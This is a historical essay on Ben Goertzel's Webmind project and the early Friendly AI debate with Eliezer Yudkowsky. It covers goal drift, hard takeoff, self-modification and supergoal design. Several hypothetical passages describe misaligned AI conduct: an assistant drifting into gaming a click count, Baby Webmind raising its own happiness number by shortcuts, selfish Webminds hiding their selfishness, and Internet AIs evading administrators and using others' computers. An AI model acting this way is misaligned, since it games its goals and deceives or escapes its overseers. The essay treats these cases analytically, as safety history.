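# Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog: three attempts at general AI and their makers' views on safety

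## The people, the aim and the idea of Friendly AI

Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog were three successive attempts to build a machine with general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training, led all three with a changing group of colleagues, starting in 1997. Webmind was a New York start-up that failed when the dot-com boom ended. Novamente was a small company that supported itself with contract work, and OpenCog is an open-source project that began in 2008 with Novamente's code. None of them became the thinking machine Goertzel had forecast.

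The three projects also belong to the early history of AI safety, because Goertzel spent much of this time arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that a general AI could be a catastrophe unless its designers first worked out how to make it benevolent and keep it so. Yudkowsky's institute nevertheless sponsored OpenCog for a while. Most of the record comes from the participants, especially Goertzel, who wrote some of it while looking for investors.

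### General and narrow AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and reason across many kinds of task, whereas a narrow AI can do only one kind. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only search through chess positions. Almost all the AI that people used or studied in the late 1990s was narrow.

In *Webmind*, an overview of his first system, Goertzel (2001) still used the term "real AI"; a year later, Goertzel (2002) used "artificial general intelligence". His working definition of intelligence was "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". This definition concerns only behaviour, so it leaves open how a system works inside. It also doesn't require the system to pass for a human, which Goertzel thought a poor target for a program without a body. Pei Wang, Webmind's first paid employee, had a related definition,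 in which an intelligent system adapts to its environment with too little knowledge and computing power, and with deadlines to meet. Goertzel's definition depends heavily on the word "complex", and he conceded that whether a given set of goals is complex enough is a subjective judgement.

Generality is also a matter of degree. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, Goertzel says that a human would probably do very badly at running a maze in 275 dimensions. Humans are far more general than the commercial AI he was comparing them with, but one can imagine minds that are far more general still.

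Goertzel borrowed an explanation of why so few people tried to build AGI from Peter Voss, a freelance AI theorist and entrepreneur. Voss reckoned that 80% of people in AI don't believe in general intelligence, only in a large collection of skills. Of those who do believe in it, 80% think it is impossible or a very long way off. Of the rest, 80% work on specialised projects because these bring faster results, which suits companies and universities. That leaves about one AI researcher in 125 working on AGI. Voss then excluded 80% of that group for having what he considered the wrong conceptual framework, which leaves one in 625. The percentages must be guesses, since he uses the same round figure four times, but the incentives he describes are real.

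Goertzel added two reasons. AI researchers had formed their theories on weak computers, so they had learned to study parts of the mind separately and assume that the parts would later fit together. Japan's Fifth Generation project, the one big attempt to put everything together, had failed. Goertzel blamed its lack of any theory of the mind, but he thought most of the field had concluded that integration itself was the mistake.

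A few projects had originally aimed at general intelligence. Goertzel listed Cyc, which began in 1984 and tried to write down common sense in formal logic, along with the psychologist Allen Newell's SOAR and Rodney Brooks's robot Cog at MIT. He wrote that Cyc and SOAR had become less ambitious and that Cog would need decades. He saw no evidence that anyone outside Webmind had a serious and complete design for a digital mind. But Webmind had just closed and he was looking for new backers, so he had an incentive to say this.

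### Goertzel and the global brain

Goertzel earned a PhD in mathematics and then taught mathematics, psychology and computer science, including in New Zealand and Australia. During this time he wrote four academic books that treat the mind as a complex, self-organising system, in which order arises from many small interacting parts.

Goertzel also had a larger hope. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), a memoir of Webmind that he wrote a week after it closed, describes a "global brain", an intelligence beyond the human that would emerge from the world's computers and networks. (The Russian computer scientist Valentin Turchin had published similar ideas in the early 1970s, as Goertzel later learned.) Goertzel thought that nobody could build such an intelligence, but that somebody could seed it by putting a program on the Internet that could read everything there, understand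 much of it and write new material back. The whole network might then change state, roughly as water does when it freezes, with an ordinary computer acting as a neuron and a powerful one as a whole brain region. Webmind, which he founded with five others, was supposed to supply the seed. In *World Wide Brain*, Goertzel (2002) expected this "global Web mind" to merge humanity with its technology, which raised worries about individual freedom.

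### Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and SL4

Yudkowsky was younger and held no university post. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he was born in September 1979 and wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at 17. In this circle, the Singularity meant a future point at which technology changes too fast for an individual human mind to follow. Goertzel and Yudkowsky did much of their arguing on SL4 (for "Shock Level Four"), an e-mail list about superhuman AI and similar prospects. The first message on the list went out in February 2000.

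In July 2000 Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. Its official purpose at the start was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 it changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

So the Institute also meant to build a general AI. Yudkowsky had spent the late 1990s wanting superhuman AI as soon as possible, by any method that worked, and turned to the question of its morals only around 2000. Goertzel, though he disagreed with Yudkowsky, also wanted AGI to be built and hoped "very much" that it would bring about a Singularity.

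### Self-modification, hard takeoff and goal drift

An AI self-modifies when it rewrites its own code or design, especially to become more intelligent. Suppose a program spends much of its time sorting lists, finds a faster way to sort and rewrites its code to use it. The program now works a little faster, including when it looks for the next improvement.

A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human to far greater intelligence, driven by self-modification. If a program took a year to double its own speed, for example, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, and the endless series would fit into two years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, and nobody knew whether it would. Goertzel acknowledged that self-modification might run into unforeseen limits.

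Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how quickly AI would reach superhuman intelligence. Goertzel expected it to take "years rather than hours". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, planned for weeks or hours, partly out of caution, just as a bridge designer should assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. But he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. He called an AI designed to improve itself a "seed AI".

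Goal drift is gradual, unintended change in what a system aims at as it modifies itself. For example, a software assistant might be meant to keep its owner well informed. In one rewrite, it saves computing time by counting the articles the owner opens, since well-informed people tend to open a lot of articles. Later versions have only the count as their goal, and each is better than the last at raising it. The owner ends up with a stream of worthless articles that are hard to resist opening, though no human or machine ever decided to change the goal.

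### The argument of *Creating Friendly AI*

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to be, and stay, benevolent towards humans. He first planned a short paper on it, but eight months later he had a text more than twice as long as the rest of the work it was meant to go into. He announced this on 18 April 2001 in an e-mail headed *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, when he was 21.

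Yudkowsky's working assumption was that a "Friendly" AI would respect what people want. It should not cause involuntary pain, death or alteration, should try to do something about them where it finds them, and should try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings. But he spent little of the document on this definition. He thought the hard part was building an AI that wants to learn what Friendliness is and keeps wanting to as it grows. He ruled out any method that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would eventually fail. He also advised designers to assume that they couldn't restrain the AI by force.

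His solution starts from the structure of goals. A supergoal is a system's top goal, which all its other goals serve. Those other goals are subgoals and have no value of their own. For example, people get into the car to drive to work, and they drive to work to do a job. If the job disappears, they no longer have that reason to get into the car.

In the kind of system Yudkowsky wanted, an event gets its value from what it is predicted to lead to. In his example, a mind rates doing A at 23.75 and not doing A at 8.94, so A has an advantage of 14.81. Some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, so E's value is 0.83 × 14.81, or about 12.29. If the rating of A later drops to 19, its advantage shrinks to 10.06, and E's value falls to 8.35 without anyone having to adjust E.

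If Friendliness is the only supergoal, the AI still has reason to improve and protect itself, because a more capable Friendly AI can do more good. Friendliness never has to overrule these other goals, since they get all their value from it. A plan that doesn't serve Friendliness has no value to the AI. Yudkowsky warned programmers who want the AI to concentrate on self-improvement not to make that a second supergoal. He said they should work out why they want it and build that reason into the AI.

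A young AI won't be able to see all these connections, so the programmers have to vouch for some of them. Yudkowsky used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, to show how that could work. Suppose the AI gives only a 10% chance to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, curiosity works in 10,000, and the programmers say so in 9,000 of those. It doesn't work in the other 90,000, but the programmers mistakenly say it does in 9 of them. The programmers therefore recommend curiosity in 9,009 worlds, and it works in 9,000 of those, so hearing the recommendation raises the AI's confidence from 10% to 99.9%. The result depends on how rarely the AI expects a false statement. Yudkowsky admitted that the programmers also vouch for that, though the AI can test their reliability later.

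An AI that can rewrite anything in itself can rewrite its goals. Yudkowsky argued that a Friendly AI would choose not to make its goals unfriendly, because it would judge that change as it judges any other action, by the goals it has now. It can predict that unfriendly goals would probably lead to unfriendly acts, so it finds the change undesirable. Yudkowsky also wrote that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI", because one that sees no reason for a rule will eventually remove it. Rules that designers add from outside, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, therefore lack the protection that Friendly goals have.

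This reasoning seems to apply equally to bad goals, since an AI with a slightly wrong idea of Friendliness would have the same motive to protect the error. Yudkowsky saw this and proposed that the AI treat its own goal code as evidence. A line of code would show only that the programmer thought it right, and the AI could then ask whether it was. The AI would still need some standard to judge by, and Yudkowsky accepted that some circularity might be unavoidable, because the AI would be using its goal system as a whole to judge the system's parts.

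As a reason to think that a capable Friendly AI wouldn't throw its goals away on purpose, the argument is pretty convincing. It has much less force against goal drift. The news assistant never faced a choice between informing its owner and raising a count; the substitution slipped in as an efficiency measure. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to find and repair errors like that so long as its core desire to be Friendly was sound, but this presupposes that the core survives the early stages, when the AI is least able to check its own work. He himself wasn't sure that anything programmers did would last if the system that took off was stupid enough. And there was no AGI to test any of this on. (Goertzel's own objection, a year later, was that a goal as specific as kindness to humans wouldn't stay at the top of a radically nonhuman mind.)

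Goertzel admired the work nonetheless. In an endorsement at the front of version 1.0, next to one from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, he called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". The endorsement lists him as chief technology officer of Webmind, which had closed ten weeks earlier.

Yudkowsky came to think less of his early work on Friendly AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he replaced his earlier account of what Friendliness is. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalled that in 2001 he had still seen Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure", and had not yet admitted to himself that the goal system he designed in 1997 would have wiped out the human species. On his homepage, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. According to the Alignment Forum,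 "AI alignment" replaced the term "Friendly AI" around 2015.

### The three projects

Goertzel is the source for Webmind's money and staff, and Timelines for OpenCog's beginnings.

| Project | Years | Legal form | Source of money | Peak staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Webmind | 1997–2001 | Start-up company | A co-founder's family, private investors, venture capital | 130, including 60 in Brazil |
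| Novamente | 2001–2008 | Limited liability company | Contract work | Not known |
| OpenCog | 2008 onwards | Open-source project | At the start, a Singularity Institute grant and Google's Summer of Code (plus donated code from Novamente) | Not known; 11 interns in summer 2008 |

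## Webmind, 1997–2001: a start-up's attempt at a thinking machine

Goertzel started the company with Lisa Pazer, who had given up her job as a Wall Street market analyst to look after her children and write fiction. Late in 1996, when he was a research fellow in Perth, Australia, she came across his article about the global brain on the Web. He moved back to the United States a few months later to build the software with her. The company was incorporated in August 1997, according to *Digital Intuition*, Goertzel's book manuscript about the system from March and April 2001. It was first called Intelligenesis and later took the name of its program, Webmind.

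Four others joined as founders: Ken Silverman, a programmer and old college friend of Goertzel's; Jeff Pressing, a psychology professor in Melbourne who traded on the Australian markets in his spare time; Paul Baclace, a software developer in California; and Onar Aam, a Norwegian philosopher, composer and programmer. Goertzel writes in his memoir of the company that Pazer was the only real businessperson among the six.

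### Money, 1998–1999

Venture capitalists turned the founders down at first. In early 1998 Pazer's family put in enough money to last a few months. The founders hoped to use parts of the unfinished AI to predict the financial markets and live on the proceeds until the AI was ready. When the seed money ran low, Tom Petzinger wrote about them in his *Wall Street Journal* column, and wealthy readers invested enough for about six more months.

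Goertzel thought a few of these investors understood the project, including a psychologist with his own theory of the mind. Most just saw clever people doing something exciting during a boom. A partner at the company's first venture capital firm, a small one in Chicago, used to pitch Webmind as "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", saying investors would either get very rich or have a story to tell about an interesting swindle.

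The markets fell in the autumn of 1998, and almost nobody in New York closed a venture capital deal. A friend's loan kept the company going, and more than once the money reached the bank only a couple of hours before payday. The Chicago firm's investment came through in early 1999. Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, then invested a substantial sum and became chief executive. When Intelligenesis (1999) announced his appointment in April, it had more than 50 staff. The venture capitalists wanted to invest more, but the founders declined because they expected sales to start soon and more capital to be easy to find. Goertzel's memoir doesn't give the size of any of these investments.

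The company then grew to 130 people, about 60 of them in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. Cassio Pennachin ran the Brazilian office. He had been a 21-year-old student in the city when he answered an online job ad in 1998 and offered to work for a month without pay. Only 45 to 50 people, mostly in Brazil and New York, worked on the AI itself.

### What the company sold

The Market Predictor was supposed to combine the work of quantitative analysts, who studied past prices, with that of analysts like Pazer, who read the news. Wall Street kept the two kinds of analysis apart. The software took standard numerical indicators, such as how much a price had varied over the last five sessions, and added indicators extracted from news text. It used statistical methods to predict whether a market would go up or down. Goertzel reported these first results on daily data in a white paper from the Intelligenesis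 years. The profits come from a year of simulated trading.

| Market | Correct direction, numbers only | Correct direction, with text | Profit, numbers only | Profit, with text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dow Jones | 63.5% | 90.0% | 63.8% | 172.3% |
| Eurodollar futures | 53.5% | 81.3% | 22.9% | 134.4% |
| Yen futures | 59.0% | 83.3% | 35.4% | 118.3% |
| US Treasury bond futures | 53.7% | 68.2% | 7.8% | 95.8% |
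| Cocoa futures | 60.9% | 82.5% | 19.9% | 30.6% |

These numbers are hard to believe. A program that could predict the Dow's direction nine days out of ten would quickly make its owner rich, but the company had trouble paying wages. John Rogers, a trade journalist who wrote about the company around the end of 1998, called the trading models "optimized". A model tuned on past prices can fit them well and still fail to predict new ones. Rogers was an outsider, but he took his figures from the company. He reported that profits rose by between 300% and more than 1,100%, and that winning trades rose from 57% to 84% on average. In the white paper's table, profit from bonds rises by about 1,130%, but profit from the Dow rises by only 170% and from cocoa by 54%. Either the company had run other tests or it gave Rogers the better results from these.

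The Market Predictor eventually traded real money in a small hedge fund. In April 2001, when Webmind announced that bankruptcy was "extremely likely", it also reported that the fund was making a healthy profit in a turbulent market. But the company planned to enlarge the fund only once it had a "more substantial track record", so there wasn't yet much evidence of how well the Predictor worked.

Goertzel had expected strong demand for a better market predictor, but found it almost impossible to sell one. Too many frauds, and clever people who had fooled themselves, were offering such systems. Potential clients looked fascinated but didn't buy, even when Siciliano was in the room. Their reluctance seems reasonable, given the claim of 90% accuracy.

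In early 1999 the company began to look for something easier to sell, and tried sorting the messages that investors post on financial message boards. It first used the Market Predictor to pick out the best ones. This worked badly because a hundred messages saying Microsoft is terrible may help predict its share price, but nobody wants to read them all. Former researchers from Waikato University in New Zealand, where Goertzel had once taught, then helped build the Classification System, a general toolkit for sorting documents into categories. One customer, NetCurrents, used it to count the optimistic and pessimistic messages about each company on the Nasdaq exchange.

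Goertzel claimed 98% accuracy for the Classification System, against 40–60% for its competitors, but he didn't say how anyone had measured this. In *Digital Intuition*, he described the methods as partly "fairly standard", with a new way of representing documents. A lead that large would be surprising for a product of this kind.

The company also had ordinary commercial problems. After a sale, its engineers spent weeks or months helping the customer use the product, and the company was slow to realise that it should charge for this work. When the bubble burst, most of the interested dot-coms could no longer afford to buy anything, and most of the big companies put off their decisions. The company had also changed its plans several times. According to Rogers's article, Pazer had just cancelled a packaged "knowledge management" product because nobody was making money in that field.

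The Market Predictor and the Classification System reused pieces of code from the AI Engine, Webmind's general AI, but did not run on it. They could also use a kind of thesaurus that the Engine produced by working out how words and concepts are related. Their sales are therefore weak evidence about whether the Engine could ever have thought.

### The psynet model

The AI Engine was based on the psynet model (from "psyche" and "network"), a theory Goertzel had developed in his academic books. It treats a mind as a population of agents that recognise patterns in the world and in one another, and create new agents to represent what they find. For example, if some agents represent news stories, another agent might detect that stories about frost in Brazil tend to come just before stories about expensive coffee, and create a new agent to represent that relation. Other agents can then find patterns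 that involve the new one. Agents also pass attention to related agents, and the model treats a thought or feeling as a group of agents that sustain one another.

Goertzel hypothesised that any such mind would organise itself as a "dual network", a hierarchy joined to a web of associations. He compared it to a library catalogue that keeps rearranging itself. "Sparrow" belongs under "bird" and "bird" under "animal", but "sparrow" is also linked across the hierarchy to "garden" and "breadcrumbs". The two structures have to fit each other, because a category is useful only if its members are strongly associated with one another.

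No real mind can keep every agent, so it has to forget, and Goertzel used forgetting to explain why minds need to reason. A mind with a perfect memory of birds could check whether birds can fall by looking up one that fell, but a mind that has kept only the general statements "birds fly" and "flying objects can fall" has to infer the answer from them. When a mind constantly creates new agents and drops the least useful ones, its contents also evolve by a kind of natural selection.

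Goertzel called the psynet model a conceptual framework rather than a rigorous scientific theory, and thought it was compatible with "a vast number of possible AI systems". He had spent years trying to turn it into mathematics without success. The model was so general that a failed program couldn't refute it, and the company couldn't use it to decide which of the many possible programs to write.

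### Nodes, links and modules

Goertzel's first program based on the model, in 1994, used up the computer's memory and did little else. He started again in April 1997 in the programming language Java, and Silverman took over most of the coding that September. This version had three main kinds of agent. Nodes stood for things, texts and concepts, and links stood for relations between them. "Wanderers" moved around the network, compared pairs of nodes and built new links between them. By 2001 there were about 100 types of node and a dozen types of link.

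Goertzel gave an example of how the system would store the sentence "John gives the book to Mary". One link, "give", joins the nodes for John, Mary and this particular book. Another link, "inheritance", records that this book is a kind of book. Two numbers, 1.0 and 0.9, follow each link.

These appear to be the two numbers that Pei Wang attached to every belief in his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), from which the AI Engine took many of its ideas about reasoning. The first, the frequency, is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. The second, the confidence, depends on the amount of evidence: in the simplest setting it is *n*/(*n* + 1) for *n* observations. If a program has seen nine birds and all nine flew, "birds fly" has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9. After 99 flying birds, the confidence is 0.99. It never reaches 1, so the program can always change its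 mind. (The team also wrote a second version of the reasoning part, Probabilistic Term Logic, which was similar but based on probability theory.)

In 1998 the team found that making the system run across many computers was a big job in itself, and that a small set of simple agents would never be enough. So in late summer it divided the system into modules that all worked on the same network of nodes and links. The modules handled reasoning, language, sorting things into categories, numerical data, evolutionary learning and "psyche", which meant feelings and motivations. Goertzel justified the change by pointing out that a human brain is also born with specialised wiring. But this was a retreat from the original hope, since he no longer thought that self-organisation alone was enough to build a thinking machine.

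The modules were supposed to work together roughly as follows. Activation spreads along the links, as in a neural network, and makes some nodes more important than others. Important nodes get more computer time. The system looks for loose associations between them, which guide the reasoning module's search for logical relations. Other processes merge nodes, split them or combine links to form new concepts, which the reasoning module then evaluates. The system deletes whatever remains unimportant.

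Webmind used a similar method to learn how to act. It stored small programs for doing things, called schemas, as nodes. It would pick an important goal that it was failing to achieve in some situation and estimate, by reasoning, how well its existing schemas would work there. It would then make new schemas out of parts that had helped with similar goals, cross the best of them with each other and add random changes. Schema learning mattered a great deal to Goertzel's plans, because an AI that rewrites its own code is, in these terms, learning a very large schema. In his experience, it also used more computing power than any other part of the mind.

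During 1999 the growing modules began to overload the code underneath them, and after a hard internal debate Goertzel had the core rewritten from scratch. He gave the redesign to Pennachin's team in Brazil, which worked on it with him and Silverman from that autumn until early 2000. The company had to pay several more months of wages with nothing new to sell. Goertzel described the result as similar to the old system but better engineered.

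### Baby Webmind

Language was the biggest problem. The team first hoped the system would learn language by finding patterns in texts, but this didn't work well enough. The team then gave the system ready-made rules from linguists' databases. This helped, but Goertzel thought a real mind would have to be able to revise such rules from its own experience. He concluded that even a complete AI Engine would start out as a baby and somebody would have to teach it.

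In the classroom Goertzel described, the teacher would have a chat window, buttons for reward and punishment, a way to enter his or her own emotions, and a display of the system's feelings. Baby Webmind's world would consist of computer files, and it could carry out several dozen operations on them. It would learn the meaning of words by comparing human life with its own. For example, moving house would be like moving a file to another directory, and eating would be like taking in a text and breaking it into parts.

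Baby Webmind's main goal would be its own happiness, which the system would represent as a number attached to a node. The number would go up when the people talking to it were happy, when it discovered something interesting and when somebody pressed the reward button. As the system matured, the programmers would manually change what made it happy, just as people have evolved to find happiness in different things as they grow up. The programmers would automate these changes later, when there were many Webminds and many teachers.

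*Artificial IQ* (Sherwood, 2000), a June newspaper article from Princeton, New Jersey, reported that Karin Verspoor, who directed the company's work on language, and her colleagues in New York were already "raising" the program. Verspoor compared the job to bringing up a child. But in April 2001 Goertzel wrote that the company had not yet got this part of the system working. He called his account of how Webmind would understand human life a "conjecture".

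### Version 0.5

At the start of 2001 the team finished version 0.5, the first in which all the modules ran together across several machines. It had millions of nodes, billions of links and more than 750,000 lines of Java code. Goertzel reported two problems, which he jokingly called "small".

The program had hundreds of parameters, numbers that controlled things like how speculative its reasoning should be, and they affected one another. Even ten parameters with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations. Finding good values takes many trials, even without testing every combination, and each trial was very slow. The program ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. The team was also still fixing bugs, so a poor result could come from a bad parameter value or a mistake in the code.

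Goertzel compared the parameters to the brain's chemical concentrations and the thickness of its nerve fibres, which evolution took millions of years to tune. The comparison was worrying because the company had only a few months' money. He planned to tune each module separately and use those values as a starting point for the whole system. He wrote that the best values for a module on its own had so far been at least acceptable in the full system.

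Goertzel also expected the team to solve the speed problem soon. One of the Brazilian engineers had just rewritten the most critical parts of the Engine in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language, and the team's experiments suggested that redesign could make the system several orders of magnitude faster. In *Digital Intuition* he allowed three to six months for this work.

### The company runs out of money

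In the summer of 2000 an overseas media firm agreed to invest several million dollars in Webmind, use its software and help sell the software in the firm's own country. The two sides then negotiated the details for eight months. According to Webmind, the firm pulled out while arranging to wire the money.

Goertzel described a second setback that isn't in the company's notice. Siciliano's friends and associates lined up another round of investment, and the company hired new salespeople from a firm that had recently gone bankrupt. Then a minor scandal about one of the investors appeared in the news, and a major part of that money fell through too. By this time the company had large debts and small revenues, and new investors didn't want to pay off old debts.

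The company laid people off in rounds for about a month. Many of them were friends of the founders, and those who had come from abroad on work visas might have to leave the country. The Brazilian staff knew little of this until they learned from a short e-mail from New York that it was their last day. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001 and planned to file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company sells its assets to pay its creditors.

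### "¾ finished"

In the memoir he wrote a week later, Goertzel called the AI Engine a "¾ finished thinking machine". The company's notice gave mid-2002 as the planned completion date. Three-quarters may have been about right as a measure of how much code was ready. Goertzel wrote that the team had written nearly all the code for a complete mind by the end of 2000, and that he could go through a psychology textbook and explain how the design dealt with each topic.

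But Goertzel admitted that the system was so inefficient that the team hadn't been able to test all of its processes "in realistic situations, or in interesting combinations". His theory was that intelligence arises from the combination of these processes, so the company had not yet tested the most important part of it. The missing quarter included making the program fast enough to use, tuning it, teaching it and finding out whether the idea was right, and nobody could know how long that would take.

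The company's earlier forecasts are another reason for doubt. Rogers reported that Webmind would be ready for commercial use by the end of January 1999. In April 1999 the company promised version 1.0 by the end of that year.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Time still to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around the end of 1998 | Webmind ready for commercial use by the end of January 1999 | A few months at most |
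| April 1999 | Version 1.0 by the end of 1999 | About 8 months |
| March 2001 | A program that can hold intelligent conversations, in 1–3 years | 1–3 years |
| April 2001 | AI Engine complete in mid-2002 | About 14 months |

The forecasts aren't all for the same thing, since a program can be useful to banks without being able to think. Still, the expected finish was further away in 2001 than in 1998. The early publicity also made the program sound more complete than it was. In the white paper, Goertzel called Webmind "the first unified computational mind", with integrated perception, action, language and memory. He later said that the modules didn't work together until 2001.

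Goertzel thought the company would have survived if one key backer hadn't withdrawn, though he called it a "cop-out" to blame everything on luck. He blamed its marketing and its slowness to learn how to sell, and wished he had hired visionary marketers even if that meant going without a few brilliant engineers. He would also have liked five years of funding at the start, as companies that design new computer chips sometimes get. He didn't think the AI work could have gone much faster, because research always runs into dead ends.

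This explanation of the company's bankruptcy is mostly convincing. Its customers were disappearing, and even a company with a good design for a mind could have run out of money in the spring of 2001. But bad luck doesn't explain why it had so little in reserve. Two years earlier, it had turned down some of the money investors offered because it was too optimistic about its own products.

None of this explains why there was no thinking machine. The comparison with chip companies assumes that Webmind's design would work, which Goertzel still needed to show, whereas a chip company starts with a kind of design that engineers already know is sound. With five years of funding, Webmind might have finished the AI Engine, or it might have made the Engine fast enough to test and found that it didn't think. Two of the staff found the Engine too complicated and left to build thinking machines by themselves.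 The people who worked on it most closely were sure they had almost succeeded, but they had also thought so in 1999, shortly before the rewrite.

Goertzel understood how this looked from outside. His memoir includes a little play in which engineers beg for money to put the nose cone on the world's first rocket. The money people reply that it doesn't fly. He clearly sympathised with the engineers, but on the evidence of version 0.5 the money people had a point. (Critics brought up the "almost finished" claim again around 2010, when they were deciding how far to trust his intuitions about the dangers of AI.)

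### What Webmind's builders thought about ethics and control

The company's technical documents contain very little about safety. None of the more than two dozen chapters in *Digital Intuition* is about ethics or control. In his design overview, Goertzel set out four steps to the Singularity: build a fairly intelligent AI, teach it programming, let it practise on simple programs, and let it improve itself. No step is about keeping it well-disposed to people. He mentioned Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, but objected to the timing of self-modification. He thought Yudkowsky wanted it to begin early, as a way to reach the first intelligent program, whereas he himself expected it only after years of teaching.

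The design would have worried Yudkowsky, who wanted every goal of an AI to serve one supergoal, Friendliness. The AI Engine started with several basic goals, such as making users happy, creating new information and not running out of memory. It could also invent new goals, including supergoals above the existing ones. In Baby Webmind, human happiness was one of three things that raised the happiness number. The plan was for the system eventually to rewrite its own code, and a clever system might find easier ways to raise that number than pleasing anyone. The documents don't discuss this possibility.

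The staff did discuss such things among themselves. In October 2000 someone on the SL4 discussion list asked Goertzel whether runaway AI worried him, and Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, copied his answer to another list. Goertzel had no "big" concerns about an AI becoming evil by itself, but he did worry about evil people using AI. He reasoned that AIs on the Internet would survive by being useful to humans and wouldn't grow up among predators and prey, so they would have no inborn urge to attack.

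Goertzel sent the answer with an excerpt from his forthcoming book, which drew on long discussions of "Webmind morality" on the company's internal mailing list. The excerpt describes an imagined society of many Webminds, each of which becomes happier when it senses that the others are happy. They give one another good answers and share resources, so the whole community becomes more intelligent. He wrote that simulations had supported this idea, though nobody had yet built a large network of Webminds.

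Then somebody adds a selfish Webmind, which does better than its neighbours because it takes help and gives none. Other people notice and release their own selfish Webminds, until the compassionate society collapses. A central authority could ban them, but Goertzel thought nobody could enforce this on the Internet. The remaining answer was ostracism: compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones, even when they lose something by it. To do this, they have to recognise selfishness from the outside. Selfish Webminds would learn to hide the signs, and some innocent ones would show them by accident. Groups with different tests for goodness might even come to see each other as bad. Goertzel doubted this would lead to war, because Webminds could change themselves much faster than humans can.

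This is a serious attempt to think about a society of AIs, and it takes deception into account. But it is mostly about how Webminds would treat each other, and it doesn't explain why Webminds that care about one another should go on caring about people.

Leitl (2000), a nanotechnology enthusiast who had been arguing with Atkins, attacked the message almost line by line. He didn't believe programs on the Internet would survive by being useful. He thought system administrators would hunt any AI that spread by itself, so the survivors would be those best at hiding and at using other people's computers. He also asked what models the simulations were based on, and thought such a question needed careful modelling rather than intuition. These are good objections, though much of his reply is abuse. He was more hopeful than Goertzel about selfishness, since he expected smart, selfish agents to find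 cooperation worthwhile.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel had also traded comments on Friendly AI on SL4, but they were putting off a fuller discussion until Yudkowsky had read the newly released documents on Webmind's design and Goertzel had read Yudkowsky's still unpublished text on Friendly AI. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine an AI whose intelligence would grow slowly within an ordinary human economy. He hoped to persuade Goertzel that very fast growth was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for it.

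By January 2001 Goertzel had a more definite prediction, which he gave in his weblog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001). He agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs would probably be free of human aggression and jealousy, but he expected them to become indifferent to people. Friendliness to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list". He thought most AIs would come to find other AIs more interesting than humans, just as most humans find other humans more interesting than animals or computers.

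He argued this from his experiments with simulated evolution, in which the starting point had made little difference. A system tends to end up in a state with a large "basin of attraction", meaning one that many starting points lead to, as rain falling anywhere in a valley ends up in the same river. If indifference has a larger basin than friendliness, random changes will eventually make most AIs indifferent, even if the first ones were friendly.

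Yudkowsky replied that evolution requires copying with errors. He said a Friendly AI would copy itself only if that served Friendliness, and it wouldn't let its copies have different goals. Goertzel answered that an AI might make an altered copy of itself to test an improvement without risking its own mind. He accepted that the first AIs able to copy themselves would probably want friendly offspring, but doubted that this would still be true of the 99th generation.

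Goertzel and Yudkowsky were thinking of different kinds of mind. Goertzel assumed that friendliness would be one of many weighted goals, as in the AI Engine, and such a weight can easily shrink a little with every generation. In Yudkowsky's design, every other goal got its value from Friendliness, so none could gain weight at its expense. Yudkowsky's answer works only if somebody can build such a mind and its copies are faithful. Goertzel's argument implies that the kind of system he was building would sooner or later stop caring about humans, and he had no plan to prevent this.

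It also troubled him less than it troubled Yudkowsky. The qualities he valued in people were intelligence, love, compassion and creativity, and he believed these would continue in other forms of life. He thought AI could make human life happier, but accepted that it could also make it worse or cause it to dwindle. In *Creating Internet Intelligence*, his book from the Webmind years, he looked forward to the global brain, though he expected it to make the human race as we know it obsolete.

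### After the closure

When the company broke up, its New Zealand office set out to rebuild the Classification System and sell it, and the Market Predictor's hedge fund continued with its own backers. One programmer went home to Bulgaria to build a thinking machine alone, and he thought it would take three months.

Webmind's best-known former employee is Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. According to Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, an online career listing, he was a senior software engineer at Webmind from September 1999 to May 2001. He began a doctorate at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA in 2003 and is now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist.

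A handful of Americans and a few dozen Brazilians kept working on the AI Engine without pay. Some lived on their savings or their spouses' incomes, while others took paid jobs and programmed in the evenings. Goertzel called possible investors and wondered whether he would end up like Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor who designed a mechanical computer but never finished it. Later in 2001, he and some of these colleagues started a smaller company, Novamente.

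## Novamente, 2001–2008: general AI research paid for by contracts

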